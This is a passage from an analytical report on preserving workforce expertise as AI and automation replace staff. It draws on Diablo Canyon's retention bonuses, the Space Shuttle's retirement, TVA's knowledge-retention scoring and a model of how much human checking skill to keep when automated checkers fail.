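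NNSA could also wait while the Navy kept its old warheads in service for another year. Canada, by contrast, had to keep paying 290,000 employees while it trained new advisors. NNSA could also recover old plastic from dismantled bombs, but a hospital has no similar supply to draw on because this year's patients need new diagnoses.

The United States may face the same problem with other weapons materials. In 2020 a GAO official told Congress that future weapons would need explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993, according to The War Zone. Los Alamos National Laboratory now has a research centre whose work includes preserving knowledge.

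But preserved records do not replace practice, which is easy to postpone. NNSA stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 because other programmes needed the money, even though it had named Fogbank as one of its greatest risks. A company that pays staff to practise tasks that its AI system normally does will likewise be tempted to cut that practice in every budget, especially if the system has not failed recently.

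## Paying workers to stay in jobs with an end date

NNSA saw no reason to keep the people who made Fogbank, but an employer that needs its staff for a few more years can pay them extra to stay. California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant and the US Space Shuttle programme both had planned end dates, and both needed experienced people to operate safely until then. Automation did not threaten the workers' jobs in either case, but they faced the same choice as people who expect a machine to replace them. They could leave while other employers were hiring, or stay and risk having to look for work later.

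### What waiting costs a worker

Suppose that a technician who looks for work today has a 90% chance of finding an equally good job. After the plant closes, the chance will be only 60%, because hundreds of colleagues will be looking too. Failing to find such a job costs $60,000 in lost earnings. Leaving now therefore costs an average of $6,000 (10% of $60,000), and waiting costs an average of $24,000 (40% of $60,000). Retention pay has to exceed the $18,000 difference.

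A bonus paid on the last day can keep a worker who would leave early if the same amount were spread over the year. Suppose that the plant closes in a year, and the technician's chance of finding a job stays at 90% for ten months before dropping to 60%. If the employer raises pay by $20,000 a year, the technician will have collected about $16,700 of it after ten months. Staying for the last two months would bring in another $3,300, but the lower chance of finding a job would cost the technician $18,000. If the employer instead pays the whole $20,000 on the last day, the technician would lose all of it by leaving after ten months, and so stays. A general raise is better for attracting recruits, who may want an obsolescence rent before they join.

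Employers can also reduce the cost of waiting by helping workers find their next job. If this help raised the technician's chance of finding work after the closure from 60% to 80%, waiting would cost the technician only $6,000 more than leaving now, and a much smaller payment would be enough to make staying worthwhile.

### The contract at Diablo Canyon

In 2016 the utility PG&E agreed with labour and environmental groups to close Diablo Canyon's two reactors in November 2024 and August 2025. Until then it needed operators with federal licences and technicians who knew the plant's equipment. Dalzell (2016), in *Update on Diablo Canyon from Tom Dalzell*, told members of the electrical workers' union IBEW Local 1245 that the union had negotiated a 25% annual bonus, followed by severance pay.

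PG&E and IBEW Local 1245's *Letter Agreement No. R3-16-22-PGE* (2019) sets out the detailed terms. Employees could commit to stay from September 2016 to August 2020, from September 2020 to August 2023, or for both periods. PG&E paid them a bonus of a quarter of their base salary for each year. They had to repay all the bonuses they had received for a period if, before it ended, they quit, retired, moved to another PG&E job away from the plant or were dismissed for misconduct.

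Repayment made leaving more expensive as time went on. An employee with a base salary of $130,000 earned $32,500 in retention pay each year. Someone who left just before the end of the first period would have had to repay three years of retention pay and would have lost the fourth, a total of $130,000, or a year's base salary. Someone who left the day after the period ended could keep all of it.

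That sudden drop worried PG&E. In IBEW Local 1245's *Letter Agreement 21-06 DCPP Hiring Hall Flexibility Materials Department* (2021), the company and the union acknowledged that more people might leave now that the first period was over. They let one department bring in temporary workers through the union's hiring hall during 2021.

The contract also protected workers if PG&E laid them off or the plant closed early. They kept the money already paid and received a share of the current year's payment. Employees who stayed to the end of their commitments could spend six months on full pay looking for another job within PG&E, although PG&E deducted that pay from their severance if they found nothing. Those who took a lower-paid job in the company kept their old rate of pay for up to three years. In the technician's terms, these promises raised the chance of a good job after closure and reduced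 the loss from not finding one.

The second period ended 14 months before the first reactor was due to close and almost two years before the second. After that, workers would have had mainly severance pay as a reason to stay, at a time when other employers might have been most eager to recruit them.

### Arguments over the cost

PG&E wanted its electricity customers to pay for the programme, so it needed approval from the state regulator. The regulator's consumer advocate, the Office of Ratepayer Advocates, opposed charging customers for the first four years but generally supported charging them for the last three, according to the California Energy Commission. The campaign group Californians for Green Nuclear Power thought bonuses might be necessary only for a few hard-to-fill jobs. Both objections have some merit, because in 2016 the plant had eight years left, so many employees had little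 reason to leave yet, and PG&E was offering the bonus to everyone from managers to support staff.

In January 2018 the California Public Utilities Commission approved $211.3 million for retention, enough for an annual payment of 15% instead of 25%. The plant's independent safety committee told a state senator that 15% seemed inadequate, based on its members' dealings with staff. A speaker quoted in New Times said the plant could manage if 14% of its skilled workers left, but that losing more would be a serious challenge. That September, the legislature ordered the commission to fund the programme in full.

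| Date | Decision | Annual payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | PG&E's proposal | 25% of base pay | $352.1 million |
| January 2018 | Regulator's first decision | 15% | $211.3 million |
| Late 2018 | Decision after the new law | 25% | $352.1 million |
| September 2024 | Extension to November 2030 | 25% | $390 million |

Jordan Cunningham, one of the law's sponsors, estimated that the law, including its $85 million to help local communities cope with the closure, would add 18 cents a month to the average customer's bill. Even an expensive programme costs each customer little when millions share the bill, but a private firm replacing its accounts department would have to cover the full cost itself.

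The dispute also delayed the bonuses. PG&E paid none in 2017 and two years' worth, $104.6 million, in 2018. Staff had worked for more than a year towards a bonus that the regulator might have refused.

### Whether the bonuses kept people

PG&E's testimony to the regulator, *Diablo Canyon Power Plant Employee Retention Program* (2023), reports that more than 90% of eligible employees completed the first period and nearly 97% joined the second. If 90% of a fixed group stay for four years, about 2.6% leave each year. By mid-2022 the safety committee found that most operators and control technicians, the people the plant most needed, were still there. In 2017 a member of the committee had said they did not believe that everyone would stay to the last day and then find a job the next, according to KCBX (2017).

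It is much harder to show that the workers stayed because of the bonuses. PG&E's testimony gives no turnover figures from before 2016 and no comparison with other plants. The best test would be to compare departures with those at a similar plant that announced its closure but paid no bonuses. Failing that, monthly departures from 2016 to 2018 would help, because the regulator cut the promised bonus from 25% to 15% and it was later restored. A rise in resignations after the regulator's decision would suggest that the money mattered, although many employees knew that lawmakers were trying to reverse the cut.

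The completion rate may overstate how well the programme retained workers. PG&E could not pay anyone under the programme until 2018, so people who left before then may not be counted as failing to complete the first period. The 97% is the share who joined the second period, and some of them may have left before it ended. PG&E originally based its costs on keeping about 1,500 employees until August 2023. That year, it reported 1,217 employees at the plant but used a figure of 1,329 to estimate the cost of extending the programme. The second figure may be higher because staff elsewhere who supported the plant were also eligible. The workforce therefore seems to have shrunk by more than the completion rate suggests, though PG&E may have chosen not to fill some posts. In June 2022, it paid about 22 people at the plant to leave through a voluntary severance scheme aimed at experienced staff.

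A lack of similar jobs nearby could also explain why people stayed. Diablo Canyon is California's only remaining nuclear plant, so an operator who wanted to keep working in nuclear power would have had to leave the state. Salaries were also high, averaging about $150,000 in 2023 before bonuses. Many employees with houses and children in San Luis Obispo County would probably have stayed without being paid extra to. But the lack of similar jobs would also have made it harder for everyone to find work after the closure, which gave the most employable people a reason to leave early.

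If many workers would have stayed without a bonus, PG&E spent most of the money on people who did not need it. If the bonuses persuaded 280 people to stay, a fifth of a workforce of 1,400, then the first programme, which cost $347.4 million, cost about $1.2 million for each of them. Paying only the people most likely to leave would be cheaper, but an employer cannot easily tell who they are, and employees who want a bonus have good reason to say they are thinking of leaving.

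Even so, the programme could have been worth its price as insurance. In 2022 PG&E paid $45.6 million in bonuses, equal to about 11 days of the plant's wholesale electricity sales. In 2020, when electricity prices were much lower, the bonuses equalled about 40 days of sales. If a shortage of licensed operators had shut the reactors for longer than that, PG&E would have lost more in sales than it paid in bonuses.

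### What happened when the closure was postponed

In August 2020 a heat wave caused power cuts across California, and lawmakers began to worry about losing Diablo Canyon, the state's largest power plant. In September 2022 they voted to keep it open for five more years. The first reactor was then due to close in 26 months, and the staff's second commitment period was due to end in 12.

PG&E still had staff who knew the equipment and which work on it had been put off. Because they expected the plant to close in 2025, they had postponed some maintenance and cancelled some improvements. In December 2022, a team from across the plant began reviewing records and interviewing colleagues to find out what the reactors would need to run until 2030. *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* (Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter, 2023) describes the results for the safety committee. The team considered about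 560 possible projects and concerns and put about 200 of them back on the list for action. It also returned about 200 of more than 12,000 routine maintenance tasks to their original schedules. It had finished its first review by the end of January.

A new workforce could have read the same records, but would have found it harder to judge which postponed repairs mattered. Some of the team's decisions needed more than a list of overdue tasks. For example, PG&E had cancelled the replacement of an ageing system that helps shut down the reactors in an emergency. The team chose to keep the old system because the manufacturer had started making spare parts again and the replacement was so new that it might have failed early.

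The reactors then ran past their original closing dates. The second did so in August 2025, according to PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Enters Full Extended Operations* (2025). The California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee's *SEUC Oversight Hearing on Electricity Reliability* (2025) reports that in 2024 the two reactors produced 94% of the electricity they could have produced at constant full power.

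PG&E needed its staff to keep the plant open, but World Nuclear News' *State regulators approve Diablo Canyon continued operation* reported that regulators also required a federal licence, a $1.4 billion loan and continued evidence that the extension was reasonable. The loan and licence would have been of little use in 2024 if a third of the operators had left. PG&E had introduced the bonuses to close the plant safely, but they also gave California the option of keeping it open.

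PG&E then had to persuade the same people to stay longer. It offered another 25% a year until November 2030, split into four shorter commitments of 12 to 36 months. By 2023, 23% of employees could retire, and PG&E expected this to reach 34% by 2028. A 63-year-old may be willing to promise another 16 months but not another four years. For the first two commitments, PG&E pays only after each period ends, so it doesn't have to recover money from people who leave early.

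Community Legal Services, which represents residential customers, wanted PG&E to stop the payments two years before closure, close to what the first programme had done. The final settlement kept the payments until closure but cut the total from $407.1 million to $390 million, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Denying Intervenor Compensation Claim of Community Legal Services* (2025). Together, the two programmes will cost about $737 million.

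### The end of the Space Shuttle

In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that NASA would retire the Space Shuttle once it finished building the International Space Station, which he expected in 2010. NASA had to keep flying safely with workers, most of them employed by contractors, who knew their jobs would end.

In 2005 GAO found that NASA had made little progress on a detailed plan for keeping workers with critical skills. The agency was busy getting the Shuttle flying again after the loss of Columbia in 2003. It also hadn't settled what would replace the Shuttle, so it could not tell workers which of them it would need afterwards. By then Congress had allowed NASA to pay its own employees larger retention bonuses, but this did not cover the contractors' staff.

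The Shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia, safely each time. Its workforce could still solve difficult problems near the end. In late 2010 engineers found cracks in the fuel tank for Discovery's last flight, traced them partly to brittle metal, and reinforced the tank before the launch in February 2011. Bonuses may have helped keep these workers, but so may loyalty to the programme and a lack of other work. Unemployment in Florida, where the Shuttle was launched, was above 10% throughout 2010. We also can't tell from the safety record how many experts had left, because a programme can lose some of them without having an accident.

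The last Shuttle flight landed in July 2011, and the United States did not launch astronauts again until May 2020, on a SpaceX capsule. In between, it bought seats on Russian spacecraft. NASA had cancelled Constellation, its next crewed programme, which some Shuttle workers had hoped to join.

Keeping the Shuttle's staff after 2011 would not have closed the gap by itself, because each flight used up a large fuel tank and NASA had stopped making new ones. California could reverse its decision to close Diablo Canyon because the reactors still worked and the people who ran them were still there. An employer that wants to be able to go back after switching to an AI system has to keep the old equipment, software and suppliers as well as the staff.

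### When nobody knows the end date

Even at Diablo Canyon, the closing date was less certain than the contract implied. In January 2018 the head of the state regulator said the plant might have to close as early as 2020 or 2022, according to Pacific Coast Business Times. It is now due to close in 2030. In April 2026 the federal regulator renewed the reactors' licences until 2044 and 2045, although Power Magazine notes that the state legislature would have to approve any operation beyond 2030. The original contract covered early closure but not a delay, so PG&E needed a new law, new union agreements and another decision by the regulator.

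AI makes this problem worse because there is no licence expiry date to tell managers when the jobs will end. A manager may expect a system to be ready in one year and still be waiting after three, and the system may never replace the staff. A hospital that had started paying its radiologists extra in 2016 to stay until AI took over would still be paying the extra now.

A fixed payment loses its effect when a project runs late. Suppose the technician from the earlier example could earn $5,000 a year more elsewhere, and the employer offers $25,000 when its new system is ready. If the technician expects that to take a year, waiting costs $18,000 from worse job prospects and $5,000 in lower pay, so the offer is just enough. After a year, the employer says it needs two more. Waiting will now cost another $28,000, which is more than the payment, so the technician leaves just when the delay has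 made experienced staff more valuable. If the payment grew by $5,000 for each extra year, it would reach $35,000 and the technician would stay.

An employer could pay staff for staying once the AI system has proved reliable, instead of on a fixed date. For example, a payroll department that plans to replace 50 specialists could put 20% of their salaries each year into an account that it cannot use for anything else. It would release the money once the system had run for six months and passed a test on randomly chosen cases. To be 95% confident that the system makes mistakes in fewer than 1% of cases, a tester would have to check about 300 and find no errors. If the department dismissed specialists before the system passed, it would have to give them their money immediately, plus a penalty, so it could not save by letting them go early.

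Under such a contract, the Canadian government would have owed its pay advisors more money for every month that the Phoenix software kept failing its tests, which would have given the executives a reason to plan for delay.

Specialists who earn more while the system is failing have little reason to help it succeed, and they are often the best people to find its mistakes. An outside tester should therefore choose the cases and judge the results. The contract also needs a final date when the specialists receive their money even if the system has not passed, so that neither side can prolong the test indefinitely. If the employer still needs them after that, it has to make a new offer.

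The test would also miss some failures. A payroll system might handle 300 ordinary cases correctly and still get a rare type of back pay wrong. Before releasing its specialists, the department could run the system for a full year, including the annual pay rise and the end of the tax year, and test it on difficult cases from its own records. The department would have to pay the specialists for longer, but they would still be there when the unusual cases came up.

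## Recording and passing on what experts know

Retention pay delays an expert's departure, and an employer can use the extra time to pass on what the expert knows. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a publicly owned American power company, began developing a method for this in 1999, when it faced a wave of retirements rather than automation. According to TVA's *Knowledge Retention*, the company's employees were nearly 47 on average, about four years older than was usual for electric utilities, and 30 to 40% of them might leave within five years. Some had helped to build the plants they ran. Past job cuts had left few younger colleagues to take over from them.

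### Deciding whose knowledge to record first

TVA scored each employee from 1 to 5 on how soon they would retire and from 1 to 5 on how hard they would be to replace. The table condenses the scoring guide in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2006).

| Score | Expected retirement | Difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This financial year or next | Critical, unique and unwritten knowledge; 3 to 5 years to learn |
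| 4 | Third financial year | Critical knowledge, partly written down or shared; 2 to 4 years |
| 3 | Fourth financial year | Important knowledge that documents or colleagues can supply; 1 to 2 years |
| 2 | Fifth financial year | Clear procedures and good training exist; under a year |
| 1 | Sixth financial year or later | Common knowledge; recruits need little training |

Multiplying the two scores gives the priority. At 20 or more, the manager must act immediately and write a replacement plan with deadlines. At 10 to 15, the manager only has to think ahead about how to fill the job.

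Suppose a warehouse planner will retire next year. Her colleagues know most of her work, and a recruit could learn it in 18 months, so she scores 5 × 3 = 15. A turbine engineer will retire in the third financial year. He is the only person who can diagnose a certain vibration, and a successor would need four years to learn how, so he scores 4 × 5 = 20. The engineer has the higher priority, although he will leave later.

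If the engineer planned to stay one year longer, he would score only 3 × 5 = 15, and his manager would not have to act yet. But his successor needs four years of training, so waiting another year would guarantee a gap. The scoring prompts action too late for the people who are hardest to replace. Comparing the time each worker has left with the time needed to train a successor would avoid this problem.

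The scores also depend on knowing when people will leave. TVA asked its employees when they planned to retire. About 80% gave a date, and TVA assumed that the rest would retire at 56. In the 2005 financial year, 64% of those who retired did so earlier than TVA expected, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006). TVA's personnel department thought that some employees were uneasy about how managers would use the dates, and that others knew too little about their pensions to plan ahead.

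The TVA Office of the Inspector General reported in a follow-up review that by 2013 TVA had switched to a statistical model, which TVA called 92% accurate at predicting the total number of departures. But an employer also has to know who is likely to leave to decide whose knowledge to record, and TVA was still working on predictions for individuals.

### Interviews, remedies and handover

Once TVA had chosen an employee, an interviewer asked four kinds of questions. General questions included what the employee would tell a successor if they had only one day left. The others were about tasks, such as how to test a machine; facts, such as whom to call for a spare part; and patterns, such as which sounds seem alarming but are harmless. The first interview produced only a list of topics, and TVA later collected details on the ones that mattered.

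Managers chose those topics by rating each one as low (1), moderate (3) or high (5) for importance, rarity and difficulty of recovery, then multiplying the ratings. The engineer's knowledge of the vibration might score 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and his list of suppliers 3 × 3 × 1 = 9.

TVA could then write the knowledge down, train someone, find another source for it, or change the equipment or process so that nobody needed it. For example, if only one person can repair an old machine, it may be cheaper to replace the machine.

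The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) gives three examples from the interviews. A foreman called Byron could judge whether pipes were corroding inside by tapping them with a wrench and listening. TVA had him coach several colleagues and filmed him at work. Donna, who prepared important reports once a year, already had detailed files and only needed to explain them to her successor. Managers worried most about losing Ron, an engineer who knew several critical systems, until they found that two or three others knew each system nearly as well. TVA concluded from its assessments that less knowledge was at risk than it had thought.

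A 2004 plan for replacing an engineer at TVA's Sequoyah nuclear plant shows how a handover could work. The engineer analysed piping with software that no other plant used. A graduate could become proficient in about six months but would need two years of practice to answer urgent questions quickly. The plan named a successor and a backup. The successor would take an outside course, carry out trial tasks under the engineer's direction and help him assemble a reference library. The engineer's retirement score of 5 meant he would leave within about two years, so even an immediate start left almost no time to spare.

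TVA reviewed such plans every year and added people whose retirement had come closer.

### How other nuclear plants adapted the method

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) included the Sequoyah plan in its guidance. Its 2017 *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* keeps TVA's scores but applies them to anyone who may leave, whether through retirement, promotion or a new job. It also recommends a plan for every employee who scores 5 for difficulty of replacement, whatever their leaving date. Under this recommendation, the turbine engineer's manager would start a plan even if the engineer meant to stay another ten years.

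The agency added an organisation-wide step in which managers list the skills each department needs and count how many people have each one, now and after expected departures. For example, a department that needs two reactor specialists and has two will be one short when either retires. The count also covers skills needed for future projects, which current employees may not have.

Managers should review one another's scores, because the IAEA found that they tend to mistake their best performers for people with unique knowledge. An excellent technician may just be faster at work that ten colleagues can also do.

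The agency's case studies suggest that few employees hold knowledge that needs urgent attention.

| Nuclear plant | Employees assessed | Employees of most concern |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Verde, United States, 2013 | 2,254 | 20 at high risk (0.9%) |
| South Ukraine, three departments | about 1,270 | 30 key experts (2.4%) |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria, 2016 | 225 | 5 needing urgent action (2.2%) |

The plants used different definitions, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. At South Ukraine, the method mattered more for technical support staff than for operators. Operators had full procedures, systematic training and reserve staff, while support staff often had neither clear procedures nor anyone to replace them.

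On these figures, retention pay could be much cheaper if it were limited to a few workers. If Diablo Canyon had paid its 25% bonus only to the 2% of its staff who were hardest to replace, the bonus would have cost roughly $1 million a year instead of about $50 million. That would have protected expertise, but not the number of operators the plant needed to run.

### Missing results

TVA won a national award for its method in 2003, and *Fortune* praised the method in 2006 (*How to plug your company's brain drain*). John Deere, Chevron and the World Bank adopted many of its techniques. But TVA called its results preliminary and published no figures showing that the interviews and plans helped successors do better work.

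TVA did not always follow the method either. In April 2006 it had 41 high-priority positions, 23 of them in its nuclear division. The TVA Office of the Inspector General found that the divisions responsible for the other 18 had not told the personnel department about their progress. Some divisions may have passed on the knowledge without reporting it, but TVA could not tell.

The IAEA's case studies mostly count activities, such as interviews held and experts identified. One of the agency's suggested tests of success is whether an organisation has carried out more than 80% of its plans, which an employer could pass even if nobody read the manuals it produced.

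The Palo Verde case study comes closest to reporting an outcome. The plant began assessing employees after a period of poor performance, and by 2013 an industry body had rated it "excellent". But a plant under pressure from its regulator changes many things at once, and the case study does not separate the effect of preserving knowledge from the effects of the other changes.

Employers could measure the effect of interviewing departing experts more directly. When many experienced mechanics left Delta Air Lines in the mid-1990s, the remaining staff took much longer to diagnose and repair aircraft, and the airline's cost per seat-mile rose, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategies for Preventing a Knowledge-Loss Crisis*. An airline could interview a random half of its departing mechanics, then compare repair times on the aircraft those mechanics had looked after with repair times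 on the aircraft the other half had looked after.

### What each method can pass on

The best method depends on whether an expert can explain the knowledge and how often a successor gets to practise it. The table draws on the methods in the IAEA's guidance and adds phased retirement, in which people work fewer hours for a few years before stopping completely.

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
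|---|---|---|
| Documents | Facts, contacts and fixed procedures | Leave out what the writer takes for granted |
| Recorded interviews and video | Reasons for past decisions; visible techniques | The viewer cannot ask questions or get feedback |
| Mentoring | Judgement and physical skill | Takes the time of two people and leaves no record |
| Phased retirement | Rare problems and seasonal work | The expert may leave sooner than planned |
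| Rehiring retirees | Occasional problems that a successor cannot solve | The employer may put off training anyone |

Donna's reports needed only documents and an explanation. Byron's film can show where he strikes a pipe, but a beginner needs someone to tell them whether they have heard the right sound. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, made a similar distinction. It captured its researchers' knowledge in diagrams, texts and filmed interviews. For the skilled workers who make its equipment, it relied on mentoring, master classes and specialised training, because it judged that nobody could write down what those workers knew. Even the researchers' knowledge was slow to record. Rosatom's pilot project identified more than 300 people with critical or unique knowledge and produced nine multimedia courses.

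An interview cannot record what the expert does not know, such as the impurity that made Fogbank work. A successor who works beside the expert for long enough might still notice it.

A long overlap also matters for rare events. Suppose a fault occurs at random, once every two years on average. During a three-month handover, there is about a 12% chance that the expert and successor will see it together. If the expert instead retires gradually over three years and comes in whenever the fault occurs, the chance is about 78%. A simulator can provide practice sooner, but only for faults that somebody thought to include.

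Rehiring retirees similarly lets an employer wait until the fault occurs, provided the retirees are healthy, willing and still familiar with the equipment. TVA also used retirees as instructors. Along with higher entry requirements and other changes, this may have helped it cut some training programmes from four years to two and a half.

Mentoring can be combined with written records. The IAEA warns that mentoring passes knowledge from one person to another without leaving a record, so the same problem can recur when the successor leaves. A successor who writes the manual while learning the job is likely to notice steps that the expert would leave out.

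### Using AI to capture expertise

AI can learn from records of experts at work without anyone interviewing them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published the best-known study of this in 2025. A company gave more than 5,000 customer support workers an AI assistant trained on the conversations of its successful staff. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most, according to *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026). The assistant spread ways of handling conversations that the best workers may never have put into words.

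This is stronger evidence than the nuclear plants offer, because it measures how well people worked rather than how many interviews took place. But customer support is unusually easy to learn from. The work consists of conversations, so the company already had a record of it. The company also had many similar cases and could soon see which workers handled them well.

Much technical work lacks these advantages. Byron's tapping left no transcript, and a fault that occurs every two years gives an AI system about five examples in a decade. Someone would have to film the work, attach sensors, ask the expert to explain each decision or, as Ford did, have veterans rebuild the training data. Computer code is easier because it is a complete record of what a program does, though often not of why someone wrote it that way.

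Like the models the IRS trains on past audits, the customer support assistant needs skilled people to keep supplying good examples, for instance when the company launches a new product.

Office workers now pass on expertise by using AI. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* points out that a refined prompt contains a worker's judgement, and that a collection of good examples preserves a standard of quality. An accountant who corrects an AI assistant's treatment of leases 50 times has shown it how she thinks about them. If her employer keeps those corrections, they may be useful after she leaves, or help the employer manage without her.

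### Why experts may hold back

TVA mostly interviewed people who were about to retire and could share their knowledge without risking their jobs. A 45-year-old whose employer hopes to automate the work might lose their job by doing the same. The high response to TVA's questionnaire is therefore little reason to expect workers who fear replacement to be as open.

Suppose an insurance specialist earns $80,000 a year and could earn $60,000 elsewhere. She expects her job to last another five years if she keeps her methods to herself, but only two if she teaches them to an AI system. Teaching the system would cost her $20,000 a year for three years, or $60,000, so a $2,000 bonus would not persuade her to do it.

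She can also hold back without refusing, by describing the official procedure accurately but leaving out the shortcuts. An interviewer who does not know the job is unlikely to notice.

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* cites research showing that people begin to withhold knowledge when they expect others to use it against them. It also cites recent studies that link withholding to insecurity about AI and the threat of automation. These studies do not prove that AI causes the withholding, because bad management could cause both the insecurity and the secrecy. Some employers have also had this problem without AI. At Atomenergomash, Rosatom's engineering division, experts had little motivation to prepare their own replacements. The IAEA lists fear of losing status or a job among the reasons that experts refuse to share knowledge, along with the belief that it is their own property. Some experts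 also think they know nothing worth sharing, and a good interviewer may be enough to persuade them otherwise.

Workers have more to lose by withholding what they know when an AI assistant is available. Someone who avoids the assistant keeps their methods private but loses its help, and may look slow beside colleagues who use it. Customer support workers have even less choice, because they cannot hide a good answer from the company without also hiding it from the customer.

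Withholding knowledge also protects workers less when several people have it. If two specialists know the same method and one teaches it to the AI system, the other gains nothing by withholding it. Each may accept far less than $60,000, fearing that the other will accept first. A union could prevent this by negotiating for both. A specialist with unique knowledge can bargain alone, and the employer has the most to lose if she refuses.

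### Guarantees and payments

An employer could pay the insurance specialist slightly more than $60,000 for her knowledge, or guarantee her job for five years. The guarantee would cost up to $240,000 in salary for the last three years, but she would still be working during that time. The payment is cheaper if the employer is sure the system will be ready in two years, but the guarantee also keeps someone who can do the job if the system is late.

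A guarantee has to be believable. An expert has less reason to trust a promise from a manager who may leave next year than a union contract that entitles her to her remaining salary if the company breaks the guarantee.

Nuclear companies have tried milder incentives. ČEZ, which runs the Czech Republic's two nuclear plants, offered experts training, foreign conferences, an annual prize for the best report on their experience, and money for exceptional contributions. It found that these offers encouraged people to share, but its case study gives no figures. Atomenergomash offered career advancement and a special pension programme. Kozloduy decided that its staff already shared knowledge willingly and needed no extra incentive. None of these companies asked its experts to train a machine that might replace them, and none compared workers who received an incentive with similar workers who did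 not.

How an employer pays the expert also affects what it gets. Paying for each document rewards long manuals, while a single payment in advance gives the expert no reason to check whether anyone has understood. The insurance company could pay half when the specialist finishes recording her methods and half when a successor or the AI system has correctly decided a sample of her old cases without her help. As in the payroll department's test, someone other than the specialist should choose the sample and include difficult cases. The sample should also include some cases she had passed to a colleague, to show whether her successor knows when to ask for help.

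## How much human checking ability to keep

Even an employer that keeps good records of what its experts know has to decide how much of the work people should be able to check without the machine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes a way to calculate this. The employer first names an error that its staff must be able to catch, such as a wrong pension deduction. It then works out what evidence they would have if the automated checker stopped working, and whether their skill would last until help arrived.

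The paper's main example is a company whose engineers use an automated analysis service to help review changes to important software. If the service fails, the changed software may still run, so the company can keep releasing changes that nobody has properly checked.

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to illustrate how the problem works. Its numbers are invented and do not measure any real organisation.

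### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

In the model, evidence of an error comes from what an untrained person would notice, from the skill of trained staff, and from the automated checker. To add these together, Gan and Gan use a standard measure from psychology, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good cases wrongly flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. The measure has to include false alarms because someone who rejected every case would catch every error.

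Suppose that staff working without the checker catch half of all errors and wrongly flag 5% of good cases. Their *d′* is 1.645, which squares to about 2.71. The squared values of independent sources add up, so if an untrained person would supply 0.25, the staff's skill supplies the other 2.46. Adding a checker with a squared value of 6.25 raises the total to 8.96, and the staff then catch 91% of errors.

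The organisation in the model bears all the harm from errors it misses. It loses 15% of its staff's skill each period and chooses how much practice and training to pay for to minimise its total cost. The table compares three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each checker works for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Checker's evidence | Staff skill | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
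|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation catches almost every error until the checker fails. Its staff then catch 21.5% of errors, while people with no training would catch 12.6%.

The organisation lets skill decline because skill adds little while the checker works. One more unit of staff skill would raise detection from 99.3% to 99.5%. If the same staff had the weakest checker, the extra unit would raise detection from 53% to 64%. It would help even more during a failure, raising detection from 21.5% to 37%, but after any period in which the checker works, the chance that it fails in the next is only 3%. The organisation gives up practice before training because practice takes staff away from faster automated work, while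 a small amount of training takes few resources.

Nobody in the model is careless. The best checker is still worth having, because over the long run the organisation that uses it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During failures, though, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems would need the greatest investment in training, and the model gives a reason why employers may not make that investment.

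The result depends on the checker doing part of the same job as the staff. Some tools make expertise more valuable, such as those that produce detailed images only a specialist can interpret, and improving such a tool could lead an employer to train more people. Even in the model, skill and the checker can reinforce each other when staff are allowed to wrongly flag at most about 2% of good cases and still miss most errors.

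How long each failure lasts also matters. In the illustration, the checker is out of action 20% of the time, with failures lasting about eight periods on average and about 33 working periods between them. If failures came at random for the same 20% of the time, each would last little more than one period on average. With random failures and the middle checker, the first unit of skill would be worth 2.46 to the organisation at any time. With long failures, it is worth only 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed, so the organisation has most reason to invest after a failure has begun, when it is too late to prepare. An employer cannot work out which pattern to expect from a supplier's promise that its checker works 80% of the time.

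### Calculating the reserve

Training that starts when the checker fails cannot help until the trainees have learned something. Suppose an employer needs a skill level of 1 throughout a failure, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins.

| Periods since failure | Skill, starting at 1 | Skill, starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
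| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An employer that starts with exactly what it needs falls short after one period. To last until the new training counts, it has to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372. In general, the starting level must be at least

*K* ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1)

where *K* is the skill the employer needs, *q* is the share that survives each period, and *L* is the number of periods before new training counts. If checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if the failure ends sooner, a smaller reserve is enough.

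When skilled people leave early, they take their skill with them, so the employer has to pay for a larger reserve. The hypothetical railway company needed 75 signal technicians, who take four years to train. If 8% leave each year and no trainees are on the way, it has to start with about 96. If the threat of automation doubles the leaving rate to 16%, it needs about 127. But if eight trainees already on the course qualify in each of the next three years, about 92 are enough even at the higher rate. An employer that cancels its training course because it expects a machine to do the work therefore needs many more experienced staff to be safe, just when they have the most reason to leave.

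The skill an employer needs depends on how many missed errors it can tolerate. Staff need a skill level of 8.31 to catch 90% of errors without the checker while wrongly flagging only 5% of good cases. That is 3.4 times what the organisation with the middle checker keeps. With the same 10% loss and four-period delay, they would have to start at about 11.4.

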